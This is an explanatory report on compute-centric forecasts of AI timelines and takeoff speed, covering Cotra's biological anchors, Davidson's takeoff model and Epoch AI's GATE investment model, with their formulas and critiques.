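# Compute-centric models of AI timelines: how they are built, what their investment feedback loops capture, and what they miss about new kinds of hardware

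## What compute-based timeline models forecast and how their parts fit together

A compute-centric model of AI timelines forecasts when AI will reach a given level of ability, based mainly on the computing power, or compute, that developers can put into training and running AI systems. The modeller estimates how much compute a system at that level would need, projects how much a developer will be able to afford in each future year, and finds the first year in which the developer can afford enough.

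Most discussion centers on three models. *Draft report on AI timelines* (Cotra, 2020) presented the model now called Bio Anchors, developed at Open Philanthropy, a funder since renamed Coefficient Giving. *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023), also from Open Philanthropy, extended it into the Full Takeoff Model. *GATE* (2025), from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, includes similar mechanisms in a model of the whole economy.

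The three models forecast slightly different things. According to Epoch AI's 2022 summary of Bio Anchors, Cotra forecast the year in which an AI project could afford to train a "transformative model", one whose copies would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Davidson forecasts the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means AI that could readily perform nearly all cognitive tasks as well as a human professional. GATE projects the share of work that AI automates each year, along with output and investment, rather than a single date.

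An AI ability can exist for years before it affects wages or output, and Davidson leaves out most of the delay between developing a system and deploying it. A forecast of AGI by 2030 and a forecast of no major effect on labour until 2045 could both be right, as Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) point out in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND review that language models largely drafted and human researchers checked.

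### What training and running an AI system consume

Most current AI systems are neural networks, very large collections of adjustable numbers (parameters) that together turn an input into an output. During training, computers repeatedly run examples through the network, measure how far the output is from its target, and adjust the parameters slightly. Running new inputs through the trained network is called inference. Both training and inference consist mostly of multiplications and additions, which forecasters count in floating-point operations (FLOP). FLOP/s is the number of these operations per second.

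Nvidia's H100 is a graphics processing unit (GPU), a chip that does many calculations in parallel. Epoch AI puts its price at about $30,000 and its speed at about 10^15 FLOP/s, or 3 × 10^22 FLOP in a year. GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020, took about 10^23 FLOP to train, according to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective on the blog Astral Codex Ten. A single H100 at full speed would need more than three years to do that much computation, and about 80 years to do the roughly 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP used to train Google's PaLM. Because these quantities differ so much, forecasters count in orders of magnitude (OOMs). One OOM is a factor of ten, so PaLM took about 1.4 OOMs more compute to train than GPT-3.

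Training is a fixed cost. The developer pays once, and can then copy the finished parameters as often as it likes. Inference costs compute every time anyone uses the system. The two can partly replace each other, because a smaller model that spends longer on a problem can match a larger one that answers quickly. Epoch AI assumes in GATE that 1 to 2 OOMs of extra inference can stand in for about 1 OOM of training, and that the exchange runs out after a few OOMs. (Those figures rest on a 2023 analysis, so they predate the reasoning models that developers began to release in late 2024.)

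Roughly, training compute determines what the best system can do, and inference compute determines how many copies of it can run. Davidson therefore says AI can "perform" a task once a system is good enough at it, but can "automate" the task only when there is also enough compute to run copies in place of all the people who now do it.

### Why forecasters track compute

Developers also need data, algorithms and people, so organising a forecast around compute needs justification. Much of it comes from scaling laws, the finding that a model's performance improves along a smooth curve as developers add compute and data. Sarma and colleagues describe each doubling of an input as bringing a consistent fractional improvement. If the curve holds, forecasters can use projected compute to roughly predict performance.

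*The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) concludes from 70 years of AI research that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". Sutton's explanation is that the cost of computation falls exponentially, so far more of it becomes available over any period somewhat longer than a research project. Methods that can use the extra computation then overtake those that depend on researchers' knowledge of a particular domain. This generalisation from history gives modellers a reason to track compute, but it doesn't provide numerical estimates to use in a model.

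Some of the reasons for basing Bio Anchors on compute were more practical. Compute has a standard unit, unlike data and algorithms. Several network designs also sat unused for decades until researchers had the hardware to make them competitive. Epoch AI's summary adds that training compute had grown ten-billion-fold since 2010, while algorithmic efficiency had grown only 44-fold since 2012.

That comparison is outdated, and the 44-fold figure came from image classifiers. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reports a later calculation by John Crox, who used Epoch AI's data on frontier systems and found that each year physical compute grew 3.6-fold and algorithms became 3.0 times as efficient. On those numbers, algorithms account for nearly half of the growth. Forecasters can still build their models around compute only because they convert algorithmic progress into an equivalent amount of compute.

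### The identity that the models share

The converted unit is effective compute: physical computation multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. Algorithmic efficiency is how much one FLOP is worth with current algorithms, in FLOP of a base year, usually 2020. In Davidson's example, one FLOP with 2025 software might do the work of ten with 2020 software. For the largest training run in a given year,

effective compute = S × H × D

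where S is algorithmic efficiency, H is hardware price-performance (the FLOP that a dollar buys) and D is the number of dollars that the developer spends on computation for the run. *Transformative AI and Compute*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, shows the same three factors multiplying together in Bio Anchors. In GATE, Epoch AI measures H in FLOP per year per dollar of hardware, since a chip goes on working after its purchase, but the structure is the same.

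Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and so the growth rates add:

g(effective compute) = g(S) + g(H) + g(D)

Adding growth rates works for OOMs per year, or any other logarithmic rate, but not for ordinary annual percentages. If spending doubles and chips become twice as cheap, spending and compute per dollar each grow by 100%, but total compute grows by 300%. In OOMs, each doubling is about 0.3, and the total growth is their sum, 0.6.

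*What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, an undated slide deck on Davidson's framework, estimates each part of the sum for the preceding decade. Higher spending contributed about 0.5 orders of magnitude (OOMs) a year, cheaper compute 0.1 and better algorithms 0.4, for a total of 1 OOM, or tenfold growth each year. Spending can't keep growing at that rate indefinitely because budgets and the world's supply of chips are limited. For the years in which AI takes over most tasks, the deck's guesses are 0.3 for spending, 0.2 for cheaper compute and 0.8 for algorithms. The total rises to 1.3 because faster progress in hardware and algorithms more than offsets the slower growth in spending.

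To get a date, these models divide the gap between current and required compute, in orders of magnitude (OOMs), by the growth rate per year. If the largest training run uses 10^26 effective FLOP and the requirement is 10^32, the gap is 6 OOMs, which takes six years to close at 1 OOM a year and twelve at half that rate. At these rates, a tenfold higher requirement adds only a year or two, whereas an error in the growth rate scales the whole wait. The requirement still matters a great deal because it is so uncertain, with Cotra's candidate medians running from about 10^28 to 10^41 FLOP.

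S is the weak point of the identity because it treats every algorithmic advance as a multiplier on compute, and Epoch AI concedes that the size of the multiplier may vary with the scale of the training run. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) argues that a single measure of efficiency also fails to distinguish doing known tasks with less compute from becoming able to do new ones. The identity also omits data, so none of its three factors would capture a slowdown caused by a shortage of good training data.

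### Timelines and takeoff speed

A timeline forecast estimates when AGI will arrive, and a takeoff forecast estimates the pace of change around that date. The date doesn't determine the pace, since AGI could arrive in 2070 after one year of rapid change, or in 2035 after fifteen years of gradual automation. Governments and firms would have much less time to react to the changes in the first case.

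Davidson measures takeoff as the number of years between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, and AI that could readily automate all of them. "Readily" means that the necessary changes to workflows would be profitable and would take an organisation less than a year if it made them a priority. He admits that 20% is fairly arbitrary. With a 5% threshold, one isolated success such as driving could mark the start of takeoff, and by 50% the world might already have changed radically.

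He again divides distance by speed. He guesses that full automation needs about 4 OOMs more effective compute than 20% automation does. He expects human investment alone to add an average of 0.5 OOMs a year, which would close the gap in eight years. When he also simulates AI's own contribution and his uncertainty about the inputs, the median falls to about three years.

Other authors measure between different start and end points, so their figures are not directly comparable with his. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Superintelligence*, measured from human-level AI to superintelligence. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, measures from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that dominates top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) reports the group's estimate for that period as 1.5 years at full speed.

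In Davidson's model, an early AGI date and a fast takeoff tend to go together. If AGI needs little compute, the extra compute needed to go from 20% to 100% automation cannot be very large either. Developers would also reach 20% while the biggest training run still used a small fraction of the world's AI chips, so they could get much of the extra compute just by using a larger share of those chips.

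### From Bio Anchors to GATE

People have forecast AI progress from raw computing power for decades. Hans Moravec, I. J. Good and Ray Kurzweil all expected large advances once hardware crossed some threshold. Cotra broke the question into parts and attached explicit probabilities. She used the human brain and its evolution as guides to how much compute would be required, then extrapolated each of the three factors separately, without letting advances in AI change the projections. *Transformative AI and Compute* describes these projections as logistic curves, which grow exponentially and later level off. For example, the price of compute halves about every 2.5 years and levels off after falling by 6 orders of magnitude.

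In Davidson's Full Takeoff Model, spending on research improves chips and algorithms, and AI does more of that research as effective compute rises. Davidson also allowed for higher maximum spending than Bio Anchors did. His median year for AGI was 2043, compared with the 2053 he gives for Bio Anchors with the same distribution of requirements. Effective compute has since grown faster than both models assumed, mainly because algorithms improved faster than either author expected (*What Happened With Bio Anchors?*).

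Davidson's model takes the pace of investment growth as an input, while GATE calculates it. In GATE, a hypothetical planner divides the economy's output among consumption, chips, research and ordinary capital to maximise the present value of future consumption. Expanding quickly costs extra, and the planner invests heavily in AI when the expected gains from automation justify it. Real investors have neither the planner's foresight nor its concern for the whole economy. Epoch AI, which developed GATE, advises readers to treat the results as a qualitative description of the dynamics.

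### Semi-endogenous growth and feedback loops

A quantity is endogenous if the model determines it and exogenous if the modeller supplies it. Progress is exogenous in Bio Anchors. Davidson and Epoch AI use semi-endogenous growth models, in which technology improves because people do research, but each improvement is harder to find than the last.

Suppose one doubling of chip efficiency takes 1,000 researcher-years and the next takes 2,000. A team of constant size needs twice as long for the second doubling, and keeping the pace steady requires a team twice as large. Growth is called "semi-endogenous" in such a model because research drives progress, but sustained progress needs a growing research effort. In the economist Charles Jones's 1995 model, that growth in effort ultimately comes from population growth, which is set outside the model. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*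 lists the AI Futures Project's 2025 model among several that still rely on Jones's framework.

AI changes where the research effort comes from. A feedback loop, in these models, is a chain in which the result for one year becomes an input for the next. *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?* sets out three, and each acts on a different factor of the identity:

- Better AI automates more tasks, its economic impact grows, and investors spend more on compute (D).
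- Better AI automates more tasks, hardware research speeds up, and compute becomes cheaper (H).
- Better AI automates more tasks, software research speeds up, and algorithms improve (S).

These loops run at different speeds. Epoch AI points out that a better algorithm raises the value of every chip already in place, while a better chip design helps only with chips developers haven't bought yet.

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) analyses the algorithm loop. The amount of AI research labour equals the compute available for research times the efficiency of the AI, so every gain in efficiency adds research labour for finding the next one. If this effect outweighs the rising difficulty of research, growth keeps accelerating even with a fixed stock of chips. The loop only softens the slowdown, without causing an explosion, if the difficulty rises faster. Which outcome occurs depends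 on how much progress a given amount of research produces.

### The order of work

A modeller who wants a date, a pace or both has to take roughly these steps:

1. Choose the milestone and the base year for algorithms. "AI can do the task" and "AI has replaced the people who did it" will give different dates.
2. Set the compute requirement, as a probability distribution and not a single number. A takeoff forecast also needs the requirement for some weaker AI that marks the start.
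3. Project spending on the largest training run, including the point at which budgets or chip supply hold it back.
4. Estimate how much a given research effort improves chips and algorithms, and where physical limits stop the improvement.
5. Connect the loops, by specifying which research tasks AI takes over at each level of effective compute and how far the remaining human tasks slow everything down.
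6. Run the model many times with different inputs, see which inputs move the answer, and compare the early years with what actually happened. Outside checks are scarce: Sarma and colleagues found no systematic independent replication of either Cotra's model or Davidson's.
7. Ask what could break the structure itself. Epoch AI notes that Bio Anchors ignores new paradigms such as optical computing, and a machine that does not compute in FLOP at all would leave the modeller without an obvious value for H.

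## Setting how much compute advanced AI would need

Nobody has yet trained a model that clearly counts as transformative AI (TAI), so we can't directly measure how much compute it takes. In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Cotra (2020) looks for evidence in the human brain, the one known case of general intelligence, and in the evolution that produced it. She asks how much compute would have been enough to train TAI with 2020 algorithms if researchers had two to five years to design the training run.

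Ajeya Cotra's estimate combines six hypotheses, which she calls anchors. For the lifetime and evolution anchors, she counts computation that biology has already done. For the genome anchor and three neural network anchors, she estimates the compute needed to train a model about as powerful as a brain.

### The lifetime and evolution anchors

The lifetime anchor is the computation a brain does between birth and about age 32, when Cotra supposes that a person reaches peak productivity:

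10^15 FLOP/s × 10^9 seconds = 10^24 FLOP

That is only about ten times the compute that went into AlphaStar, DeepMind's 2019 system for playing the video game StarCraft II. Cotra doubts that engineers could make a system learn as efficiently as a child. GPT-3 read about 100 human lifetimes' worth of text and AlphaStar had 10,000 lifetimes of experience, and neither was transformative. Babies may also be born with useful expectations about faces, language and physical objects. She therefore raises the median by 3 orders of magnitude, a choice she calls somewhat arbitrary.

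Even after that shift, the anchor gives a large probability to training runs that a company could have bought in 2020 for $30 million to $1 billion. Several companies had the money, but none had produced a transformative model. Cotra treats this as evidence against very low compute requirements under every anchor. She sets the probability of anything below AlphaStar's 10^23 FLOP to about zero and reduces the probability of values between 10^23 and 10^27 FLOP, with smaller reductions for higher values. This removes about 30% of the lifetime distribution and leaves its median at about 10^28 FLOP.

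For the evolution anchor, Cotra estimates the total computation done by all nervous systems from the first neurons to modern humans. She assumes that the average ancestor had about as much computing power as a nematode, a tiny worm whose nervous system does perhaps 10^4 FLOP/s, and that 10^21 such creatures were alive at any time. Together they did 10^25 FLOP/s for about 10^16 seconds, or 10^41 FLOP in total. Engineers could probably use less computation than evolution did, for instance by using smaller populations or clearer tests of the behaviour they want. Cotra still keeps the median at 10^41, partly because her count omits some computation, such as whatever came before true neurons. She spent less time on this anchor than on any other.

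### Training a network as powerful as a brain

For the remaining anchors, Cotra calculates

training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

F is the compute the model uses per subjective second. A subjective second is the amount of experience a person gets in one second, however fast the computer runs. P is the number of parameters. K × P^α is the number of training examples, which grows with the size of the model, and α is about 0.8. H is the effective horizon length, or how much experience each example takes.

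She sets F at about 10^16 FLOP, ten times her estimate for the brain. To get P, she notes that typical networks do 1 to 100 FLOP per parameter each time they process an input, and that working at human speed requires processing 0.1 to 10 inputs a second. She picks a ratio of about 30 FLOP per parameter per second from the resulting range. This gives the model about 3 × 10^14 parameters, slightly fewer than the brain has synapses.

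H is Cotra's biggest source of uncertainty. Epoch AI defines it as the amount of data needed to tell whether a small change to the system made it better or worse. A trainer can judge a prediction of the next word at once, but might need months to judge a business strategy. She considers values from one second to several years plausible. Because training compute is proportional to H, raising H from ten seconds to one month adds about 5 OOMs.

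The horizon may be short because most of the learning may happen at small scales. A model training to answer customer service calls, for example, probably spends much of its training learning to write sensible English, and it gets feedback on that word by word. Several researchers told Cotra that learning to predict what happens next might take up most of the training compute. But a transformative model may need abilities such as picking up new skills quickly. Evolution selected for those over whole generations, and training a model to have them might require similarly long episodes. Cotra considers a medium horizon of hours or days the most likely, because researchers could probably find ways to shorten a horizon of several months by a factor of 100 to 1,000.

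Her median is about 10^31 FLOP for the short horizon and 10^38 for the long one. The medium horizon is roughly three orders of magnitude from each, so its median is between 10^34 and 10^35.

The genome anchor uses the same F and a horizon of one to 32 years, but a far smaller P of 7.5 × 10^8, the number of bytes in the human genome. The idea is that evolution searched over compact genomes that build large brains, and researchers might be able to search a similarly compact space. Cotra is skeptical because nobody knows how to design an architecture that would allow this. She also tests the idea on a mouse, whose genome is about as long as a human's. If genome length determined the training cost, training a mouse-sized model to learn new video games within an hour or so would have cost a little over $2 million in 2020. Researchers had tried and failed to build models that learn skills that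 fast.

| Anchor | Median requirement (FLOP, 2020 algorithms) | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10^28 | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | 10^31 | 20% |
| Genome | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 10^34 to 10^35 | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | 10^38 | 15% |
| Evolution | 10^41 | 10% |
| More than any anchor implies | none given | 10% |

The weights are Cotra's own judgments, and she says they depend on intuitions that vary from person to person. The running total from the top is 35% at the genome anchor and 65% at the medium-horizon anchor, so the median of the combined distribution is around 10^35 FLOP. The distribution is extremely wide, partly because each anchor spans several OOMs.

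### Davidson's requirement and the effective FLOP gap

Davidson uses Cotra's distribution with two changes. He raises the compute requirement tenfold because AGI is more demanding than a transformative model, and he cuts the probability of needing more compute than evolution used from 10% to 4%. His median estimate is about 10^36 FLOP with 2020 algorithms.

This figure is for a model that doesn't get extra time to think. Davidson estimates that by the time developers could afford a 10^36 FLOP training run, they would have enough compute to run about 10 trillion copies of the trained model. They could instead train a weaker model earlier and use the surplus compute to let it think for longer. He guesses that this lowers the training compute needed for full automation by 1 to 3 orders of magnitude, possibly more. Including this effect makes his best-guess date about five years earlier.

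A takeoff forecast also needs the distance from 20% to full automation, which Davidson calls the effective FLOP gap. His best guess of 4 OOMs puts 20% automation at about 10^32 effective FLOP, but he considers anything from 1 to 8 OOMs plausible. His evidence is as follows:

- **Existing systems give an upper limit.** The largest training run at the time was about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, so with a requirement of 10^36 the gap couldn't exceed 11.5 OOMs. (Davidson writes 7.5, apparently a slip.) He also doubted that 10^27 effective FLOP would be enough for 20% automation, which lowers the limit to 9.
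- **Language models suggest about 5 OOMs.** GPT-3 took about 300 times as much compute to train as GPT-2. Davidson guesses that crossing the gap takes two more improvements of that size.
- **Brain size suggests about 2 OOMs.** In humans, a 10% larger brain goes with about 5 extra IQ points. Extrapolating "heroically", as he puts it, a brain ten times larger would gain 120 points, and a model ten times larger might need 100 times the training compute.
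- **Automating part of a job is awkward.** If firms have to redesign their workflows to use AI for some tasks and not others, then AI that can readily do 20% of tasks may already be close to doing all of them. This points to a smaller gap.
- **Horizon lengths may differ between tasks.** If short-horizon training is enough for 20% of tasks and the rest need long-horizon training, the gap is more than 5 OOMs.

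Only the upper limit is close to a measurement, and even that depends on the assumed requirement. The argument from brain size is especially weak because it treats AI as equally good at everything. An AI that is much better at some tasks than others could automate 20% of the economy long before it matched people overall, which would widen the gap. His estimate of 4 orders of magnitude is a compromise between conflicting pieces of evidence.

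The gap affects when AGI arrives as well as how fast takeoff is. If the compute requirement for AGI is held fixed, a wider gap means that AI starts automating research at a lower level of effective compute. AI then has longer to speed up progress before AGI, so AGI comes sooner even though takeoff lasts longer.

### From effective compute to a share of tasks

Davidson's two figures give two points on a curve, and Epoch AI uses a simple formula for the rest of the curve in GATE. C is the effective compute of the largest training run, adjusted upward for extra inference. T is the requirement for full automation, Δ is the gap in orders of magnitude, and f₀ is the share of tasks automated at the start. All logarithms are base 10.

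- If C is below T/10^Δ, the automated share stays at f₀.
- If C is between T/10^Δ and T, the share is f₀ + (1 − f₀) × (log C − log T + Δ)/Δ.
- If C is above T, the share is 1.

By default, T is 10^36.5 and f₀ is 10%. Epoch AI sets Δ as a fraction, 0.55, of the distance between T and the largest training run at the start of 2025, which it puts at 5 × 10^25 FLOP. That distance is 10.8 OOMs, so Δ is about 5.9, and automation starts to rise at about 10^30.6. For C = 10^33,

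share = 0.1 + 0.9 × (33 − 36.5 + 5.9)/5.9 ≈ 0.47

So AI can automate about 47% of tasks at that point, and each further OOM adds about 15 percentage points. (Elsewhere in the paper Epoch AI gives the fraction as 0.52, which would make the answer 44%.)

The straight line is a simplifying assumption, since the evidence doesn't show that tasks are spread evenly over orders of magnitude of compute. If many tasks needed similar amounts of compute, automation would come in bursts. Epoch AI's f₀ is also much higher than Davidson's estimate that AI in 2023 could readily automate less than 1% of cognitive tasks. One reason is that Epoch AI bases f₀ partly on automation since 1987, most of which had little to do with modern AI.

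The base years also seem not to match. Epoch AI takes T from Cotra, who measured it with 2020 algorithms, but measures algorithmic efficiency from 2025. If Epoch AI made no adjustment, the default requirement is too high by five years of algorithmic progress, which is 2 OOMs at 0.4 OOMs a year, one of the rates it cites. Users can change T, and Epoch AI describes GATE's outputs in the documentation as conditional on such inputs, not as its own forecasts.

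### Estimating the requirement without biology

Epoch AI's Direct Approach, first published in 2023, replaces the biological anchors with scaling laws for language models. These laws relate training compute to loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word). Some loss is unavoidable because human writing is partly unpredictable. The rest, r, is measured in nats, a unit of information based on natural logarithms. For each token of human text, an ideal judge gains on average r nats of evidence that a human, not the model, wrote it. Reaching odds of 20 to 1 takes about 3 nats, since ln 20 ≈ 3. If r is 0.001, the judge needs about 3,000 tokens, the length of a fairly long article.

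The modeller chooses the length of text over which the model's writing must pass for an expert's, then uses the scaling law to find the compute at which r is small enough. This gives an upper bound on the compute needed for work that consists of producing text, because a model that imitates an expert that closely could do the expert's work, but a less exact imitation might also be enough. Human judges are also worse than ideal ones at telling the model's writing from an expert's, which would lower the requirement further.

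The method still depends on extending a scaling law many OOMs beyond the data it was fitted to, and on the training text containing the relevant skills. It also leaves forecasters to choose how much text a model must pass for human over, a choice much like Cotra's horizon length. If r falls in proportion to C^−0.15, passing for human over ten times as much text would take more than 6 OOMs of extra compute, so the chosen length largely determines the estimate.

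The AI Futures Project uses time horizons measured by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled human would take to do tasks that the model completes with 50% success. According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, the AI Futures Project guessed that serious recursive self-improvement (AI speeding up its own development) would start at a horizon of between a few weeks and a few months.

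A time-horizon requirement is stated in hours instead of FLOP, so researchers can check it against existing models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) reported a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead) put the doubling time at 4 to 4.5 months. By simple extrapolation, the horizon would grow from 16 hours to a working month of 160 hours in 3.3 doublings, or about 13 to 15 months.

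That calculation depends on its start and end points, and both are uncertain. METR considers values above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and a month on METR's scale may not correspond to a month of real work. The threshold is still a guess, and it applies to self-improvement, not to automating every cognitive task. Compute also still matters, because growth in compute and better algorithms presumably drive much of the trend, and a slowdown in either could slow it.

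*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* also uses METR's results to rule out Cotra's short-horizon anchor, arguing that models can already do tasks of several hours and AGI hasn't arrived. But METR measures how long a task a finished model can complete, whereas Cotra's horizon is how much experience it takes to give a model useful feedback in training. One of her arguments for the short-horizon anchor was that skills learned over short horizons might transfer to longer tasks. If models trained mainly on short-horizon feedback can now do tasks of several hours, that is some evidence for the anchor, though the compute needed for AGI may be above the anchor's median.

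### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, argued that the amount of compute used by biology is a poor guide to how much an unknown algorithm will need. According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, he distrusted the anchors and also expected a paradigm change that modellers couldn't represent as a gain in algorithmic efficiency. People could build an airplane in 1920 but not in 1900, and it is hard to say what multiple of the resources available in 1900, if any, would have made up for the missing ideas.

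Holden Karnofsky, who helped run Open Philanthropy at the time, agreed with most of the specific criticisms of Bio Anchors he had heard. In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he defended it as a way to limit the plausible range of dates. He also thought much of Yudkowsky's critique targeted assumptions Cotra hadn't made about how developers would build transformative AI.

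Using the anchors as a bound only requires believing that some training run of a given size or smaller would work. Cotra puts the probability at 80% for a run no larger than the long-horizon anchor and 90% for one no larger than the evolution anchor. She points out that all of AlphaStar's training used less compute than evolution did in one second. If machine learning needed as much compute as evolution to reach a given level of ability, AlphaStar should have been about as capable as the earliest jellyfish-like animals.

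This is a reasonably good answer for the upper end of the distribution. A better algorithm would lower the compute requirement, so Yudkowsky's unknown paradigm is compatible with an upper bound, and he did expect AGI sooner than Bio Anchors implied. But the answer doesn't support the middle of the distribution, which depends on the weights and on the assumption that a transformative model needs roughly ten times the brain's compute. Yudkowsky's doubts apply to both.

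The upper bound is also less certain than it looks. Cotra's 90% assumes that developers have the data and training environments they need. Animals evolved on a real planet, and simulating a similar environment would take compute that the 10^41 FLOP doesn't include. Cotra says that a 25% chance of needing more compute than evolution would be defensible, and that someone could reasonably put the chance that the long-horizon anchor or less compute would be enough at about one in three.

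*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* concludes that, as of 2026, no paradigm shift of the kind Yudkowsky described had occurred and the scaling laws had mostly held. It also credits him for arguing that AGI would come before the 2050s because either deep learning would pay off quickly or researchers would find something better. Years of smooth scaling are decent evidence that compute is worth tracking, but they don't show that 10^35 or 10^36 FLOP is the right amount. That will stay untested until someone builds the system.

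### How far the date moves

Davidson reran his simulations with the distribution for required compute centred near 10^31 FLOP instead of 10^36. The median year for AI that could readily automate all cognitive tasks moved from 2043 to 2034, about two years earlier for each order of magnitude cut from the requirement.

Single runs with Davidson's best-guess inputs give a similar rate. Requirements of 10^33, 10^36 and 10^39 FLOP lead to full automation in 2038, 2044 and 2050. Bio Anchors gives 2043, 2050 and 2062 for the same requirements. Its dates are delayed more at the high end, where Cotra assumes that spending on training runs grows by only 3% a year and that AI doesn't help with research. The comparison is imperfect because Davidson also widened the effective FLOP gap from 3 to 4 to 6 orders of magnitude as the requirement rose, and a wider gap makes AGI arrive earlier.

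This is why the choice of individual anchors affects the median less than one might expect. The high and low anchors roughly cancel out, and *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reports that keeping only the anchor with a horizon of hours to days barely changes Cotra's estimates. The choice matters far more for the late dates. At least a tenth of Davidson's simulations fail to reach full automation before 2100 with his main distribution, whereas nine in ten reach it by about 2055 with the lower one.

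## Projecting how much will be spent on compute

To turn a compute requirement into a date, the modeller needs to know how quickly developers will raise D, the dollars they spend on computation for the largest training run. Davidson splits D into two factors:

D = world spending on AI compute × share of that compute in the largest run

The share can rise quickly, because a developer can buy or rent chips that already exist, but it can't exceed 100%. World spending has no such ceiling, but raising it eventually requires building more data centres, power plants and chip factories (fabs).

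### Spending rules in Bio Anchors and Davidson's model

In Bio Anchors, Cotra extrapolates spending on the largest training run until it reaches about $200 billion. According to Davidson, she then assumes that spending grows by only 3% a year. Davidson uses the same rate for growth in the world economy without AI, so the largest training run would stop taking a bigger share of world output.

Davidson thinks this is too slow. He expects AI systems short of AGI to be able to add tens of trillions of dollars a year to world output, whereas investment in AI was only in the tens of billions when he wrote in 2023. At some point investors "wake up" to the difference. His best guess is that this happens when AI can readily automate 6% of cognitive tasks, and two things then change:

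- **The largest run takes a bigger share of the world's AI chips.** The share triples each year until it reaches a cap. Davidson estimated that it had room to grow by 3 to 4 OOMs in 2023, and that this would shrink to 1 to 2 OOMs by 2030.
- **World spending on AI compute doubles about every three years.** He bases this on recent growth in semiconductor revenue, the time it takes to build a fab, and how fast countries expanded munitions production in wartime.

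His figures for the share are slightly inconsistent. He also describes the tripling as a growth rate of 72%, which is only about a doubling under his convention of continuous growth. He seems to use the lower figure in his totals, because growth in effective compute falls from 0.7 to 0.4 OOMs a year once the share reaches its cap, and a difference of 0.3 OOMs is one doubling.

Davidson caps the cost of the largest training run at about 1% of world GDP, or roughly $1 trillion, although AGI usually arrives before that in his simulations. The cost takes about 7 years to grow from $200 billion to $1 trillion at his rate and 54 years at Cotra's.

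### How GATE's planner decides

Cotra and Davidson choose spending paths that seem plausible to them. In Epoch AI's GATE, the planner instead chooses the path that maximises the present value of consumption:

∫ e^(−(β − g_L)t) × (c^(1−η) − 1)/(1 − η) dt

Here t is time in years and c is consumption per person. β is the rate at which the planner discounts the future (5% a year by default), and g_L is population growth. η, by default 1.45, sets how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. The planner can't spend more than the economy produces:

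L × c + I_Q + I_H + I_S + I_K ≤ Y

Y is output and L is the number of people, so L × c is total consumption. I_Q is spending on computing hardware, I_H and I_S are spending on hardware and software research, and I_K is spending on ordinary capital.

Because AI chips have a complicated supply chain, Epoch AI makes rapid expansion expensive:

I_Q = Q/(χ × a_Q × H) × [(a_Q × I_q × H/Q + 1)^χ − 1]

- I_Q is what the planner actually pays for new hardware, in dollars a year.
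- I_q, with a small q, is what the same hardware would cost at normal prices.
- H is hardware price-performance, in FLOP per year per dollar.
- Q is the existing stock of compute, in FLOP per year.
- a_Q is the adjustment timescale, 2 years by default. A longer timescale makes a given expansion more expensive. Epoch AI chose 2 because fabs have typically taken 1.6 to 2.2 years from the start of construction to production.
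- χ sets how steeply costs rise with the speed of expansion. The default is 4, mostly a judgment that chips are harder to scale up than ordinary capital, for which Epoch AI uses a quadratic cost.

The formula is easier to use with x = I_q × H/Q, the new hardware in a year as a fraction of the existing stock. The price per unit, as a multiple of the normal price, is then

[(1 + a_Q × x)^χ − 1]/(χ × a_Q × x)

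Suppose the existing stock would cost $100 billion at normal prices. If the planner adds 50% in a year, x is 0.5 and the multiple is (2^4 − 1)/4 = 3.75, so $50 billion worth of hardware costs about $188 billion. If the planner adds 100%, the multiple is (3^4 − 1)/8 = 10, so $100 billion worth of hardware costs $1 trillion, which is more than five times as much for twice the hardware.

Hardware also wears out:

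dQ/dt = I_q × H − δ_Q × Q

The left side is the yearly change in the stock, and δ_Q is the fraction that depreciates each year. Epoch AI sets δ_Q at 0.3, based on a supercomputer whose GPUs lasted an average of 2.8 years before failing. In the example, adding 50% increases the stock by only 20%, and adding 100% increases it by 70%. The cost formula also applies to replacements, so even keeping the stock constant costs 2.3 times the normal price.

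These penalties look too steep given recent data. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard updated in November 2026, the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If sales keep growing at that rate, the stock of chips will grow about as fast, and GATE's defaults would then put the unit price at more than ten times normal. But buyers have got 49% more performance per dollar each year since 2023. This may be because Epoch AI took the normal price from H100s sold during the AI boom, so H may already include some of the premium for scarce chips.

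### Why the planner would invest $25 trillion

Even with these costs, GATE's planner would invest about $25 trillion in AI in 2025, or 24% of gross world product, according to *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025). They explain that workers worldwide earn around $50 trillion a year, and AI could capture much of that value under full automation. Reaching full automation even a year or two sooner could then be worth tens of trillions of dollars.

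The planner also knows exactly how much compute full automation takes, whereas real investors don't and can lose everything they put in. Epoch AI points out that scaling compute up a thousandfold would cost at least a thousand times as much, so overestimating the returns would be extremely expensive. Investors can avoid most of that risk by first scaling up tenfold, seeing what the resulting products earn, and then deciding whether to continue. When Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, tried to raise $7 trillion for AI infrastructure in early 2024, investors and chip manufacturers reacted with disbelief.

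Firms would also capture only part of the value of their research. If a developer finds a better training method, its rivals can often copy it and its customers benefit from lower prices. The planner counts all of these benefits to others, which economists call positive externalities, but a firm has little reason to consider them when deciding what to spend on research.

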